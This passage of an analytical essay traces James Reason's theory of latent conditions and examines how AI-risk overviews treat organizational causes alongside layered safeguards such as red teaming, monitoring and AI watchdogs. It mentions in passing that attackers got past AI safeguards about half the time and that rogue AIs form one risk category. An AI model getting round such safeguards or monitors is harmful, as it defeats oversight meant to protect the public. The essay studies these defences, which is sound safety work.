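# Organizational latent conditions in analyses of AI catastrophe

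## What are latent conditions, and what did the original accident model say about them?

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe safety as a stack of imperfect safeguards. This image comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who also had a theory of why safeguards fail. He traced their weaknesses, which he came to call latent conditions, to decisions that designers, managers and regulators had made long before. Have writers on AI also adopted this theory and looked for causes in commercial races, company culture, incentives and gaps in the rules, or do they only use the image and assume that each safeguard fails independently?

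Reason, a professor at the University of Manchester, first studied everyday slips and turned to disasters in the 1980s, the decade of Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the fire at King's Cross station in London. His best-known statement of the theory is a short article for doctors, published in the British Medical Journal in 2000. *Human error* compares two ways of explaining mishaps. People who take the person approach attribute a mishap to the carelessness or inattention of the nurse or pilot who made the mistake, and respond with discipline, retraining or new written procedures. People who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organizations, and ask why the defences failed. Reason preferred the system approach, partly because blame is seldom deserved. In aviation maintenance, he noted, about 90 per cent of quality lapses were judged blameless.

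### Layers, holes and the two sources of holes

A layer is one of several safeguards. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns. Others are people (surgeons, pilots, control room operators) or procedures. Defence in depth means using several layers so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, described such defences as redundant (they back one another up) and diverse (they work in different ways).

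In the Swiss cheese model, a hole is a condition in which a layer of defense fails to stop a hazard. Every real layer has some. One hole seldom does harm, because the next layer usually stops whatever got through, and the holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows when holes in many layers briefly line up and let the hazard reach its victims.

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, fumbles, mistakes and breaches of procedure) by people in direct contact with the system or the patient. Their effects are immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions are lasting weaknesses that arise from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They can go unnoticed for years until they combine with active failures and a local trigger. An earlier paper,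 *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), also listed regulators and maintenance staff as sources. It defined these weaknesses as present well before anyone could have recognized an accident in the making.

The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987 involved both active failures and latent conditions. The crew's active failure was to leave harbour with the bow doors open. But in Reason's account, the crew was also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing hard for the ship to meet its docking schedule at Dover. The ship was also nose-down in the water because the tide was unusually high and the docking facilities were unsuitable. The tide was a local trigger, while the staffing, schedule and docking facilities were latent conditions created by the decisions of people other than the crew.

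Latent conditions can cause harm in two ways. They can create working conditions that provoke mistakes, such as time pressure, understaffing, fatigue, inexperience and poor equipment. They can also make lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts, procedures that nobody can follow, and faults of design and construction. The difference matters when looking for latent conditions, because the second kind can disable a defence without any mistake by the people at the controls. For example, a budget cut that leaves a night shift short of staff makes a layer fail only if somebody on the shift then makes a mistake, whereas a cut that leaves the plant with an alarm that goes off for no reason has already made a layer fail.

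Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", agents of disease that a body carries without yet being ill. Illness comes when they combine with something else, such as stress or a toxin. He argued that accidents in well-defended systems happen the same way, when several factors combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. From this comparison, he assumed that an accident is more likely when a system holds more pathogens, and that people higher in an organization have more opportunity to create them. He also assumed that complex, opaque systems hold more pathogens, although a simple system with few defences needs fewer to fail. Finally, he assumed that hardly anyone can foresee all the local triggers of an accident, but that someone with enough access and knowledge can assess the pathogens beforehand.

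The other comparison comes from Reason's 2000 article, which likens active failures to mosquitoes. They can be swatted one by one, but more keep coming. Reason recommended building better defences against them and draining the swamps where they breed. The swamps are the latent conditions, so a safety programme that only adds safeguards follows half of this advice.

Reason estimated how many problems operators initiate, using figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants from 1983 and 1984 and listed 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of these, design deficiencies 33 per cent and manufacturing deficiencies 7 per cent. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the total. That figure appears to count only failures to follow procedures,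 which were 16 per cent of the human performance problems. A stricter count could also include some of the problems caused by miscommunication or lack of knowledge. The count also depends on how far back investigators look, since they find more latent conditions the further back they go. The figures support the claim that operators are rarely the only cause, but they are too imprecise to establish an exact share.

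In 1990, Reason wrote that the pathogen comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were too vague. He said it would be worthless if investigators could find latent failures only in hindsight, each tied to the particular accident that had exposed it. It needed a set of general indicators, like blood pressure readings for organizations, and proof that they were associated with accidents across many kinds of system. Ten years later, he told medical readers without qualification that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an adverse event, but the article didn't test that claim.

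### The drawing from 1987 to 2000

Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer he had met at a conference on human error in 1981, first sketched the model on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987, when Reason was struggling with a book. Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*, a 2020 history of the model, quote Reason's recollection: "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes". Wreathall's planes showed how a healthy organization produces something and included the nuclear industry's idea of defence in depth, while Reason, a psychologist, added the holes to show how it goes wrong. *From theory to practice*, which draws on 2014 interviews with both men, also treats the theory as a joint product of engineering and psychology.

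The drawing that Reason published in 1990 will look strange to readers who know only the Swiss cheese model. It has five planes, one behind the other, and only the last represents safeguards. The first plane is the decision makers, the system's architects and senior executives, who set its goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. The second is line management, the departments such as training, maintenance and operations that carry out the strategy. The third is the preconditions for good work, meaning reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce. The fourth is the productive activities themselves, and the fifth is the defences.

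A bad decision causes a different kind of problem at each of these planes. If executives give the training department too few resources, it turns out people who do not know the system well or misjudge its hazards. Some of them then commit an unsafe act during an unusual situation, and whether it causes an accident depends on the defences in place. Executives have their own plane in this drawing because trouble starts with them. The drawing does not show good management as another barrier, like an alarm, between the hazard and its victims.

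In the 1990 diagram, managerial decisions still led to accidents mainly through someone's unsafe act. A 1993 version added a separate arrow from managerial decisions straight to the defences, showing that a management decision can disable a safeguard even when frontline workers do their jobs correctly. By then Reason had read many accident reports, including the one on Challenger, and had seen that a catastrophe could happen without any active failure. Larouzee and Le Coze consider the new path one of the more significant changes in the series, and it may be the most important one for the theory of latent conditions.

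Reason kept redrawing the model. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom and showed one route to failure through human error and another through the barriers, with double-headed arrows for feedback between the levels of the organization. It also distinguished culture, which is shaped by high-level decisions and changes slowly, from the climate of a particular workplace, which can change quickly. He soon dropped this version, and nobody seems to have adopted it.

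Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, contains two drawings of his model, which Hopkins (2023) compares in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. The elaborated drawing has a row of failing barriers at the top and a triangle underneath, in which organizational factors lead to local workplace conditions and these lead to unsafe acts. Further pathways run from the latent conditions to the barriers without passing through front-line staff. The streamlined drawing keeps the barriers, shown as slices with holes, but drops the triangle. It labels some holes as due to active failures and others as due to latent conditions, but doesn't show where either comes from. Hopkins, who defends Reason's model against its critics, thinks the streamlined drawing is better known, probably because it looks more like Swiss cheese, but less helpful because it leaves out these origins.

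Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, came up with the cheese comparison because the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings reminded him of Swiss cheese. Larouzee and Le Coze date the Swiss cheese model to Reason's 2000 article, though Reason had already published a drawing under that name in 1998, with the two kinds of hole labelled. He simplified the drawing again for the 2000 article, which appeared in a medical journal, because doctors knew less about the study of human error than people in aviation or nuclear power did. The 2000 drawing has slices, holes, an arrow and two labels, "Hazards" and "Losses".

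### What the last drawing leaves out

Much of the 2000 article's text is about the difference between active failures and latent conditions, but the drawing beside it does not mark the difference, as Larouzee and Le Coze point out in a caption. The holes all look alike. The drawing shows no executives, departments or triangle behind the slices, and no arrow from a decision to a defence. A reader who looks only at the drawing sees safeguards that happen to have holes in them.

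A survey of health professionals suggests that people do read it that way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed the 2000 drawing, with its two labels hidden, to volunteers at a conference on health care quality and on the internet. The analysis covered the 85 who called themselves quite or very familiar with the model, most of whom worked in quality management. Respondents could choose several interpretations. Nearly two thirds said that a hole stands for a weakness in the defences, which is correct but incomplete. Only a third said that it could stand for a latent error, and a fifth that it could stand for an unsafe act. The sample was small and self-selected, and Perneger had not validated the questionnaire beforehand, so the exact shares mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

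Respondents to Perneger's questionnaire were asked how to make health care safer in terms of the Swiss cheese drawing, and 89 per cent chose to plug a hole and 32 per cent to add a slice. There was no option for removing whatever had made the hole. The questionnaire could hardly have included one, since the drawing shows defences and the holes in them but not what causes the holes.

In 2000, Reason simplified the drawing for a new audience but kept his theory of causes in the text next to it. A more fully labelled version followed in 2001. Drawings circulate more widely than the articles they illustrate, so an author who cites the model may mean anything from the five planes of 1990 to four unlabelled slices, and a reader can't tell which from the citation alone.

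### From latent error to latent condition

The name of the central idea changed along with the drawings. Reason called it "latent errors" in 1988, "latent failures" in 1990 and "latent errors" again in 1993. By 1997 he had switched to "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice. Larouzee and Le Coze report from an interview that Wreathall thought a decision could leave a weakness in a system without having been an error. Reason adopted this view in his 2000 article, where he wrote that the decisions that create latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be.

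A case from the Victorian navy, which Reason describes for another purpose, shows how this can happen. In the decades after 1860, Britain was at peace with the major powers and steam was replacing sail. Officers had crews with no sails to mend or furl, so they set the men to polishing. Crews competed to have the brightest ship, and a gleaming ship became the main way for officers to win promotion. They took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until the doors shone but no longer kept out water. It was reasonable for officers to find work for idle sailors and to care about promotion, and nobody decided to make warships easier to sink.

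Decisions made under competition are often defensible but still create latent conditions. Suppose a company shortens its tests because a rival is about to release a similar product. If the rival would otherwise take the market, shortening the tests may be the managers' best option, and most other managers in their position would do the same, but the tests are still weaker. An investigator looking for latent conditions will ask what the shorter tests now fail to catch, whereas one looking for errors will move on because the decision was defensible.

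Reason had already explained in 1990 why such choices tend to favor production over safety, without assuming that managers are careless. Every organization divides limited resources between the two goals, which agree in the long run but conflict in the short run. Spending on production has fairly certain results, but spending on safety does not, because chance plays a large part in whether an accident happens. Production figures also arrive quickly and are easy to read, whereas successful safety work produces little feedback, and the signals that do come may persuade nobody until after a major accident. Managers may filter out the bad news that reaches them, for instance by blaming operators and pointing to the long list of safety devices already in place. The stack of slices in Reason's model is also a list of safeguards, so this habit is relevant to how the model is used.

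The older sense is still in use. The 2023 paper *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* gives poor management decisions and flawed technological design as its examples of latent failures. Reason's own wording was also inconsistent. In 1998 he attributed latent conditions to the failure of designers, builders, managers and maintainers to anticipate every possible scenario, which is still a kind of failure, though an unavoidable one.

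Because the wider term covers sound decisions as well as bad ones, almost any decision by a senior person might be a latent condition, and an investigator can always find one by going back far enough. Reason recognized this problem in the 1997 book, where he wrote that the search for causes remote from the event in time and place might have gone too far. The idea is useful only when someone can name the decision and the layer it weakened, and explain how it weakened that layer.

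### Independence and common cause

Each added layer multiplies the protection if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. But a common cause, which is one condition that weakens several layers at once, may make an added layer much less protective.

Reason's description of the Swiss cheese model allows holes in different defences to open together, although readers often take the model to assume that the holes are independent. He wrote that the holes keep opening, shutting and shifting, and one cause can affect several of them. On a hospital ward that is short of nurses, for example, the shortage can cause the second check of a dose to be skipped and a monitor alarm to go unanswered on the same night. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed a rival theory of accidents, says explicitly that the model assumes independence. Perneger,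 who is more sympathetic to the model, implies the same by writing that the holes open and close "at random" and line up "by chance". Neither phrase is in Reason's article, where he wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He had held this view since the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into his teapot and noticed that he had made the mistake while doing two similar jobs at the same time.

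Some of Reason's sentences do suggest chance. In 1998 he explained the rarity of big accidents by the number of layers and the constant motion of the holes, which can be read as assuming that layers fail independently. But in the same article he argued that, because the parts of a layered defence are scattered throughout an organization, only something equally widespread can weaken them all. The likeliest candidate, he thought, is safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organization treats danger. "Only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices'", he wrote. Culture would then be a common cause of failure across layers, which means the layers are not independent. Nothing else in his account requires them to be.

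Even by Reason's own account, culture is not the only condition that can affect a whole organization. In his 1990 diagram, the executives who allocate money, people and time affect every department at once, and he stressed that a single failing, such as poor training, can show up in many different forms further down. A budget or a deadline can be as widespread in its effects as a culture. Because the 1990 version puts a single plane of decision makers in front of all the others, it builds in dependence between the planes.

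Hopkins grants that if barriers were independent and each had a small chance of failing, all of them would be extremely unlikely to fail together. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that people believed were in place were not there, and that an investigator who asks why will find organizational causes, possibly only a few. He adds that real barriers often depend on one another, sometimes so completely that if one fails, the rest do too, and cites his own book on the Gulf of Mexico blowout as an example. He does not treat this dependence as an objection to the model.

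## Where do writings on AI catastrophe put organizations: among the layers or behind them?

Suppose the managers of an AI company ignore a warning from their own staff. One could call the company's review process a layer and the ignored warning a hole in it. Some authors instead treat careless companies as a separate danger, with their own chapter alongside criminals who misuse AI and AI systems that escape human control. Others argue that the managers' attitude also weakens testing, monitoring and security. An author who argues this is describing a latent condition, and so adopts Reason's theory of causes as well as his picture of the layers.

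This section compares five overviews of AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote or co-wrote three of them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for machine-learning researchers to existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is written for a wide audience. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) covers the same ground at greater length. The other two are the first and second editions of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, January 2025; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that began after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute.

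The sample is selective. Overviews are meant to cover everything, so they are more likely to mention organizations than a paper about a single safeguard. The texts also share contributors. Mazeika co-wrote two of them and belonged to the writing group for the January 2025 edition, and Hendrycks was an informal reviewer of the 2026 one. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected teams.

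| Text | Do the authors name organizational factors? | Where do these factors stand? | Do the authors treat the layers as independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) | Yes, a long list | Mostly behind the layers, as diffuse influences | They don't discuss it for layers, but deny that hazards are independent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Yes, in a whole chapter | A separate category of risk; safety culture is also a layer, and in a story a cause | The cheese figure suggests it; the text mentions correlated failures in passing |
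| Hendrycks (2025 textbook) | Yes, six "systemic factors" | Safety culture is both a layer and something that models of layers miss | Assumed in a worked example, denied in a later comparison of accident models |
| Bengio (January 2025) | Yes: leadership, incentives, culture, structure | Behind risk management in general, but not joined to the layers | Stated as part of the definition |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Yes, including competition between companies | Organizational measures are layers; incentives and governance stand behind risk management | Stated as part of the definition |

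All five texts name organizational factors, but they differ in where they put them, and most put them in more than one place.

### Diffuse factors in a guide for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to the demand that all safety research directly reduce a particular risk. They argue that older methods of analysis look for a root cause that sets off a chain of events, and so miss feedback loops, multiple causes and remote influences. They prefer to see safety as emerging from many interacting factors, which they show in a diagram adapted from Nancy Leveson, the engineer with the rival theory of accidents.

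Their list of factors is close to a list of possible latent conditions. It includes safety culture, the cost of safety features, inspection and maintenance, and the safety team's resources, such as staff, computing power and budget for data. It also includes the incentives in a research field, the prudence of leaders, social pressure and regulation. They write that pressure to produce or compete can lead teams to cut corners on safety or ignore troubling signs.

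Only some of these factors meet the standard of a named decision, a layer it weakened and an explanation of how. Reduced maintenance comes close, since a manager decides on it and equipment then fails more often. The prudence of leaders is much vaguer because it could affect any decision and any safeguard. Most factors on the list get a sentence or less, which tells researchers that they matter but is too little to trace a failure back to one of them.

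A passage on timing is closer to Reason's view. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature late can cost more or be impossible, so developers may deploy the system without it. A design choice then leaves a hole long before anyone uses the system. The estimate is old and its source concerned aircraft acquisition, so the figure may not apply to AI, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

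Their worked example shows the reverse, a technical tool improving the organization. The example is anomaly detection, meaning tools that flag unusual behaviour in an AI system. Such a tool can serve as one layer among several, and it can also help the organization, because better detectors produce fewer useless alarms and make inspection cheaper. This emphasis is natural in a guide for people who can build a detector but cannot set a company's budget. An investigator of latent conditions would also ask how an understaffed safety team affects the detector, including whether anyone tunes it, reads its alerts or has the authority to act on them.

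Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and propose that together these areas can provide defence in depth. Systemic safety, which includes work on social and organizational conditions, is thus one of four layers, although they have just described such conditions as acting on everything. They add that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent", but do not extend this point to the safeguards.

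### A chapter and a slice

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues gave organizational risks their own chapter, as one of four categories of catastrophic AI risk. They call the causes of malicious use intentional, those of an AI race environmental or structural, those of organizational risks accidental, and those of rogue AIs internal. This scheme separates the competitive pressure on a company from the company's carelessness under that pressure, though a later section covers connections between the risks.

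"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defends its separate chapter on organizational risks by pointing to disasters that happened without strong competition. The space race had largely faded when Challenger exploded in 1986. Chernobyl was a state project. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died. These cases support the claim that ending commercial rivalry would not end accidents, but they are weaker evidence that the organizations were free of pressure. According to the paper, a culture of keeping up the pace of launches overrode safety at NASA. Managers can feel pressure from a timetable even without a rival, and Reason's conflict between production and safety covers both situations.

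The chapter also contains a clear example of a latent condition. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros before 1977. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that human factors can make locks "virtually useless". The lock is a layer, and the decision to use that code made a hole in it, so the lock was worthless even if no launch officer made a mistake.

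Yet the chapter's Swiss cheese figure leaves out this kind of influence. Safety culture is one slice, alongside red teaming (testers attacking a system to find its flaws), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. According to the caption, the model shows "how technical factors can improve organizational safety", and the layers make up for each other's weaknesses, "leading to a low overall level of risk".

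In Reason's 1990 drawing, the decision makers came first, and their choices affected everything behind them. The caption reverses this, so that technical measures improve the organization. On a more charitable reading, "organizational safety" may just mean having few accidents, and technical safeguards can certainly reduce accidents. But even then, nothing in the figure connects a company's culture to the quality of its red teaming.

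### Culture as a layer and culture as a cause

A company's culture can be one of the layers and also sit behind them. Suppose an engineer sees a disturbing test result and refuses to approve a release. Her refusal stands between a hazard and the public, so it works as a layer. But the attitudes that let her refuse also affect how much time the red team gets, whether anyone reads the anomaly alerts, and whether the security staff can hire. These attitudes make the holes in the other layers larger or smaller, though they do not stop a hazard themselves.

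If culture were only a layer, a company with a bad culture would lose only that layer and could make up for it by adding another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest this when they write that the strengths of one layer compensate for the weaknesses of another. If culture causes faults in the other layers, adding one is a much less reliable remedy, because the managers who neglected the existing safeguards will also commission, staff and supervise the new one, and it may soon have the same faults.

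The two views also imply different inspection results. If culture is one layer among several, companies with a weak culture should have testing, monitoring and security about as good as other companies'. If culture lies behind the layers, several of their safeguards should be weak at once. An inspector with access to several companies could check this, although strict regulation might keep some safeguards strong even where the culture is poor.

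In practice, something is a layer rather than a cause if someone could remove it and leave the other safeguards unchanged. A required signature before release and a final external security check both pass this test fairly well. Most of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to companies are also layers by this test, including outside red teams, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and a chief risk officer who reviews important decisions. Culture fails the test, and Reason treated it as a cause when he wrote that it alone could affect all the slices.

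Listing culture among the slices therefore has a drawback, even though a good culture does sometimes stop a hazard. A reader who counts it as one safeguard among five will conclude that four remain when it fails. The paper was written for a general audience, and a simple figure is bound to omit something. But this omission matters because people remember the figure, and a few pages later the paper includes a story that the figure cannot represent.

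### A latent-condition account in all but name

In the story "Weak Safety Culture", an AI company is deciding whether to train a new model. Its chief risk officer, hired only to comply with regulation, warns that the previous model was worryingly good at hacking and that the safeguards against misuse will not be strong enough for a more capable one. The other executives disagree. One says that competitors do much less, and another says that research will improve the safeguards before the release. Outnumbered, the risk officer reluctantly signs off.

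The review process has already failed, though every step took place. The company in the story has a chief risk officer, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend in the same chapter. A rule requires the post, but the executives are free to ignore whoever holds it. This is a governance gap as well as a problem of culture. The remark about competitors shows how rivalry can do harm without threatening the company, because rivals give the executives a low standard to compare themselves with.

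A few months after the release, the police arrest a hacker who used the model to attack a large bank. The attack failed, but this inexperienced hacker got further than anyone before. The incident warns the executives of a weakness in the company's defenses, but they only update the model so that it stops giving that particular kind of help. In Reason's terms, they correct one active failure and leave the latent conditions in place.

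When the company considers an even larger model, the risk officer asks for a delay so that researchers can improve the safeguards. The executives reply that the hacker failed and that the company soon fixed the problem. The chief executive recalls the earlier warning and says that "it turned out to be fine". This is the weak feedback from safety work that Reason described in 1990. The near miss made the executives more confident, although it was evidence against their safeguards.

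The risk officer then resigns but says nothing in public, because all employees have had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. A more agreeable successor approves the plans. The agreement disables a safeguard outside the company, since journalists, regulators and customers cannot react to a concern they never hear about. The company may have written the agreement without this model in mind, as an ordinary way to protect its reputation, and it did no harm until somebody had an important concern to raise.

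The company trains, tests and deploys its most capable model with the old safeguards. A month later it emerges that terrorists have used the model to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets. Someone detects the breach, but the information has already spread.

No employee makes a slip in the story. The terrorists supply the local trigger, and executives' decisions create the holes in the defences. Reason added this direct path from management to defences to his drawing in 1993. One attitude weakens the internal review, the safeguards against misuse and the response to the first incident, so it is a common cause of all three weaknesses. If the story were drawn like the chapter's figure, only the culture slice would have a large hole, which would make the catastrophe hard to explain.

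The story illustrates the paper's view of how an organizational catastrophe would unfold, though as fiction it cannot show that companies behave this way. It also combines factors that the paper's four categories separate, since competitors, a formal but ineffective rule and complacent leadership all contribute to an attack by malicious users.

### Six pages apart in the textbook

Hendrycks's textbook discusses both the slices and the causes, in different parts of a chapter on safety engineering. It introduces the Swiss cheese model as an argument for defence in depth. The examples of layers in the caption are safety culture and red teaming. Hendrycks writes that people can improve safety by adding slices or reducing the holes. Like the answers that Perneger's respondents chose, this advice does not address what made the holes.

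Engineers measure reliability in "nines". Hendrycks and Mazeika give the formula *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a system succeeds and *k* is its number of nines. A success rate of 90 per cent gives one nine, and 99.99 per cent gives four. The textbook proposes that in many cases a new layer removes about 90 per cent of the remaining risk, and so adds a nine. Its three examples are training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an artificial conscience, and using other AI systems as watchdogs.

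Three such layers would let through one case in a thousand if they failed independently. Hendrycks describes the refusal training as stopping 90 per cent of the harmful requests that arrive, and the watchdogs as catching misbehaviour nine times out of ten. These are rates for each layer taken alone. They can be multiplied only if the requests that get past the first layer are no harder than average for the next, but an ingenious request that fools one layer may well fool another. Hendrycks calls the figure approximate and gives no measurements to support it.

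Shortly before this passage, Hendrycks warns that defences may interact. For example, someone who avoids other people to escape infection may end up with a weaker immune system. Later he notes that a normally diligent operator may become less careful because they believe a piece of technology has taken over part of the job. In both cases one safeguard weakens another. His warning does not cover latent conditions, which weaken several safeguards from outside.

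Six pages after the Swiss cheese figure, Hendrycks uses safety culture as an example of what the model misses. He groups the model with other "component failure" models, which trace an accident to a part that broke, and reports that safety engineers largely regard such models as too simple and outdated for complex systems. They cannot explain an accident in which every part works, such as the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors registered the unfolding of the legs as a landing, and the software, as designed, turned off the thrusters too early. Component failure models also handle feedback loops poorly, along with "diffuse" causes that raise the chance of many different accidents.

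To illustrate diffuse causes, Hendrycks imagines an organizer whose guests keep spilling drinks in a crowded room. Asking the clumsiest guests to be careful will not help much, but a larger room or a shorter guest list will. A model answer in *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, adds that blocking one path to an accident may leave another just as likely. Reason's advice about mosquitoes and swamps makes nearly the same point. The textbook criticizes the Swiss cheese model for neglecting a kind of cause that was central to Reason's theory. This criticism applies much more to the 2000 drawing of the model than to the article that contains it.

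The next part of the chapter discusses six systemic factors: regulation, social pressure, faith in technical fixes, competition, the safety tax and safety culture. Some of the explanations are specific, such as the one for the safety tax. Research on making a model's reasoning easier to understand takes staff and computing power that could have gone into a more capable product. It may also delay the release, and the more understandable model may perform worse. This tax explains why a company that values safety might still do too little of such work.

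Hendrycks then discusses STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents, which treats safety as a matter of keeping a whole system within limits. He says older theories assume that major accidents happen when several random events coincide, while Leveson's assumes that systems tend to migrate towards states of higher risk. For instance, competition leads employees to skip safety checks, no accident follows for a while, and the developers decide that so much vigilance was unnecessary. In a system that drifts like this, several holes can grow for the same reason. Hendrycks comes close here to denying the independence that the calculation with nines depended on, though he does not revise the calculation.

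This discussion gives a complete example of a latent condition near its end. A race between developers leads one company to spend less on information security, and as a result a powerful AI leaks. Someone with bad intentions can then use it, perhaps to release a deadly pathogen. The example identifies the decision, the layer it weakened and how. It is hypothetical and involves only one layer, but the same theory could cover several, because the company could cut its budget for testing and monitoring at the same time.

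### Independent by definition

Bengio's January 2025 edition recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defence, and mentions that some people call this the Swiss cheese model. The 2026 edition also makes independence part of the meaning of defence in depth, which it describes as "layers of independent safeguards".

A filter on a model's answers and a lock on the server room are independent in the sense that they are separate devices, but they may still fail together if the same overstretched team maintains both. A recommendation to build independent layers sets an aim, without implying that existing layers are independent. The aim is sensible, but a company that adopts it needs a way to check whether it has succeeded, and neither passage describes one.

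Both editions explain the idea with infectious disease, as the textbook does. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each work imperfectly but protect much better together. The comparison makes independence between layers look easier to achieve than it is for an AI developer. Different companies make the vaccine and the mask, and people wash their own hands, whereas a single management may control a model's safety training, filters, monitoring and security. Even in the medical case, an attitude behind the layers can weaken all of them, because a person who thinks the disease is harmless may skip the vaccine, the mask and the hand-washing.

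Bengio and colleagues extend defence in depth beyond the developer. They define it as a combination of technical, organizational and societal measures, and include controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. A supplier who screens orders for such materials does not answer to the developer's managers, so that layer could survive a bad culture at an AI company, which is a good reason to have it. This argument is weaker for organizational measures inside the company. Bengio and colleagues count those measures among the layers, but they do not ask how the rest of the company affects the other layers.

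Elsewhere, both editions place organizations behind the layers. The January 2025 edition says that risk management requires committed leaders and suitable incentives, and that culture and structure affect how well it works. Its table of risk management practices includes defence in depth. This implies that a bad culture can weaken defence in depth, though the edition does not say so explicitly. It also recommends a "system safety" approach, which considers organizational structures and human factors together with hardware and software, and recognizes that accidents have more complicated causes than the failure of a component.

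The 2026 edition has two diagrams that don't fit together well. The first shows risk management as a cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, with governance at the centre because it helps the other parts work. The second is a Swiss cheese diagram of the safeguards. If governance helps every part of risk management work, then bad governance can undermine several safeguards, so an arrow should run from governance in the first diagram to the slices in the second, but neither diagram includes one.

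Bengio and colleagues discuss commercial pressure in another section, under the heading of market failures. They note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. They also report an argument that developers' incentives do not fit well with thorough risk management. Testing before release is a layer of defence, so the point about delay identifies both a safeguard and a commercial pressure that threatens it, but they do not return to it in their passage on defence in depth.

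The authors come closest to connecting the two in their introduction to technical safeguards, where they write that the effect of these safeguards ultimately depends on the social and governance context in which people build and use AI systems. They acknowledge in general terms that causes lie behind the layers, but they do not identify which conditions weaken which safeguards, or whether one condition could weaken many. They had reason to be restrained, because they set out to summarize evidence rather than recommend policy, and they report that evidence on how well risk management works in practice is limited.

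### When a technical scope is enough

A fair objection is that nobody can write about everything. A researcher who studies filters may know nothing about boards of directors, and a result about a filter can be true whoever runs the company. For example, the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update, published in November 2025, reports that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards around half the time in tests (Bengio, 2025). A reader can understand this finding without knowing the culture of the company that made the safeguard. Dividing the work also lets specialists in organizations cover their subject properly, where an engineer might offer only a well-meaning paragraph.

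The objection holds as long as the conclusion is as narrow as the study. A test of a filter supports claims about that filter, in the tested configuration, against the tested attacks. It is weaker evidence about the same filter a year later, after a manager has loosened it because customers complained or moved its maintainers to another project. An author who only reports the test doesn't need to discuss management, but one who predicts how well the filter will protect the public is making an assumption about management and should state it.

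Claims about combined safeguards vary in how much they assume. The November update states that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection. This modest claim can hold even if the safeguards often fail together, because an added layer helps if it catches anything the others missed and does not weaken them. The 2026 edition suggests that layering can offer "much stronger protection", which depends on how often the layers fail together. The 2023 caption claims a low level of risk, and the textbook suggests a tenfold reduction for each layer. Claims this strong have to account for the organization, because a common cause of failure there could make them false.

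When work is divided, someone also has to connect the parts. The 2026 edition covers organizational practices in one section and technical safeguards in another. Specialists in each area may assume that the other will study how the two are connected, and then nobody asks whether a single budget decision could weaken the filters, the monitoring and the security in the same year.

Developers have the least justification for limiting their analysis to technical matters when they write about their own safeguards. The January 2025 edition describes a company that promised to add several defensive layers once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. An outside researcher could reasonably assess only those layers, but the company also decides how hard to test for the danger, whether a model has crossed the line, how much to spend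 on the layers and whether to delay the release until they work. Each of these decisions could open a hole in the defenses, and the people who make them also describe the safeguards.

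## How much protection is lost when layers share a cause?

Suppose an AI developer has four layers of defence, and each fails to stop a hazard one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is the product of the separate chances: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. For any number of independent layers with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the product rule is

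P(all fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

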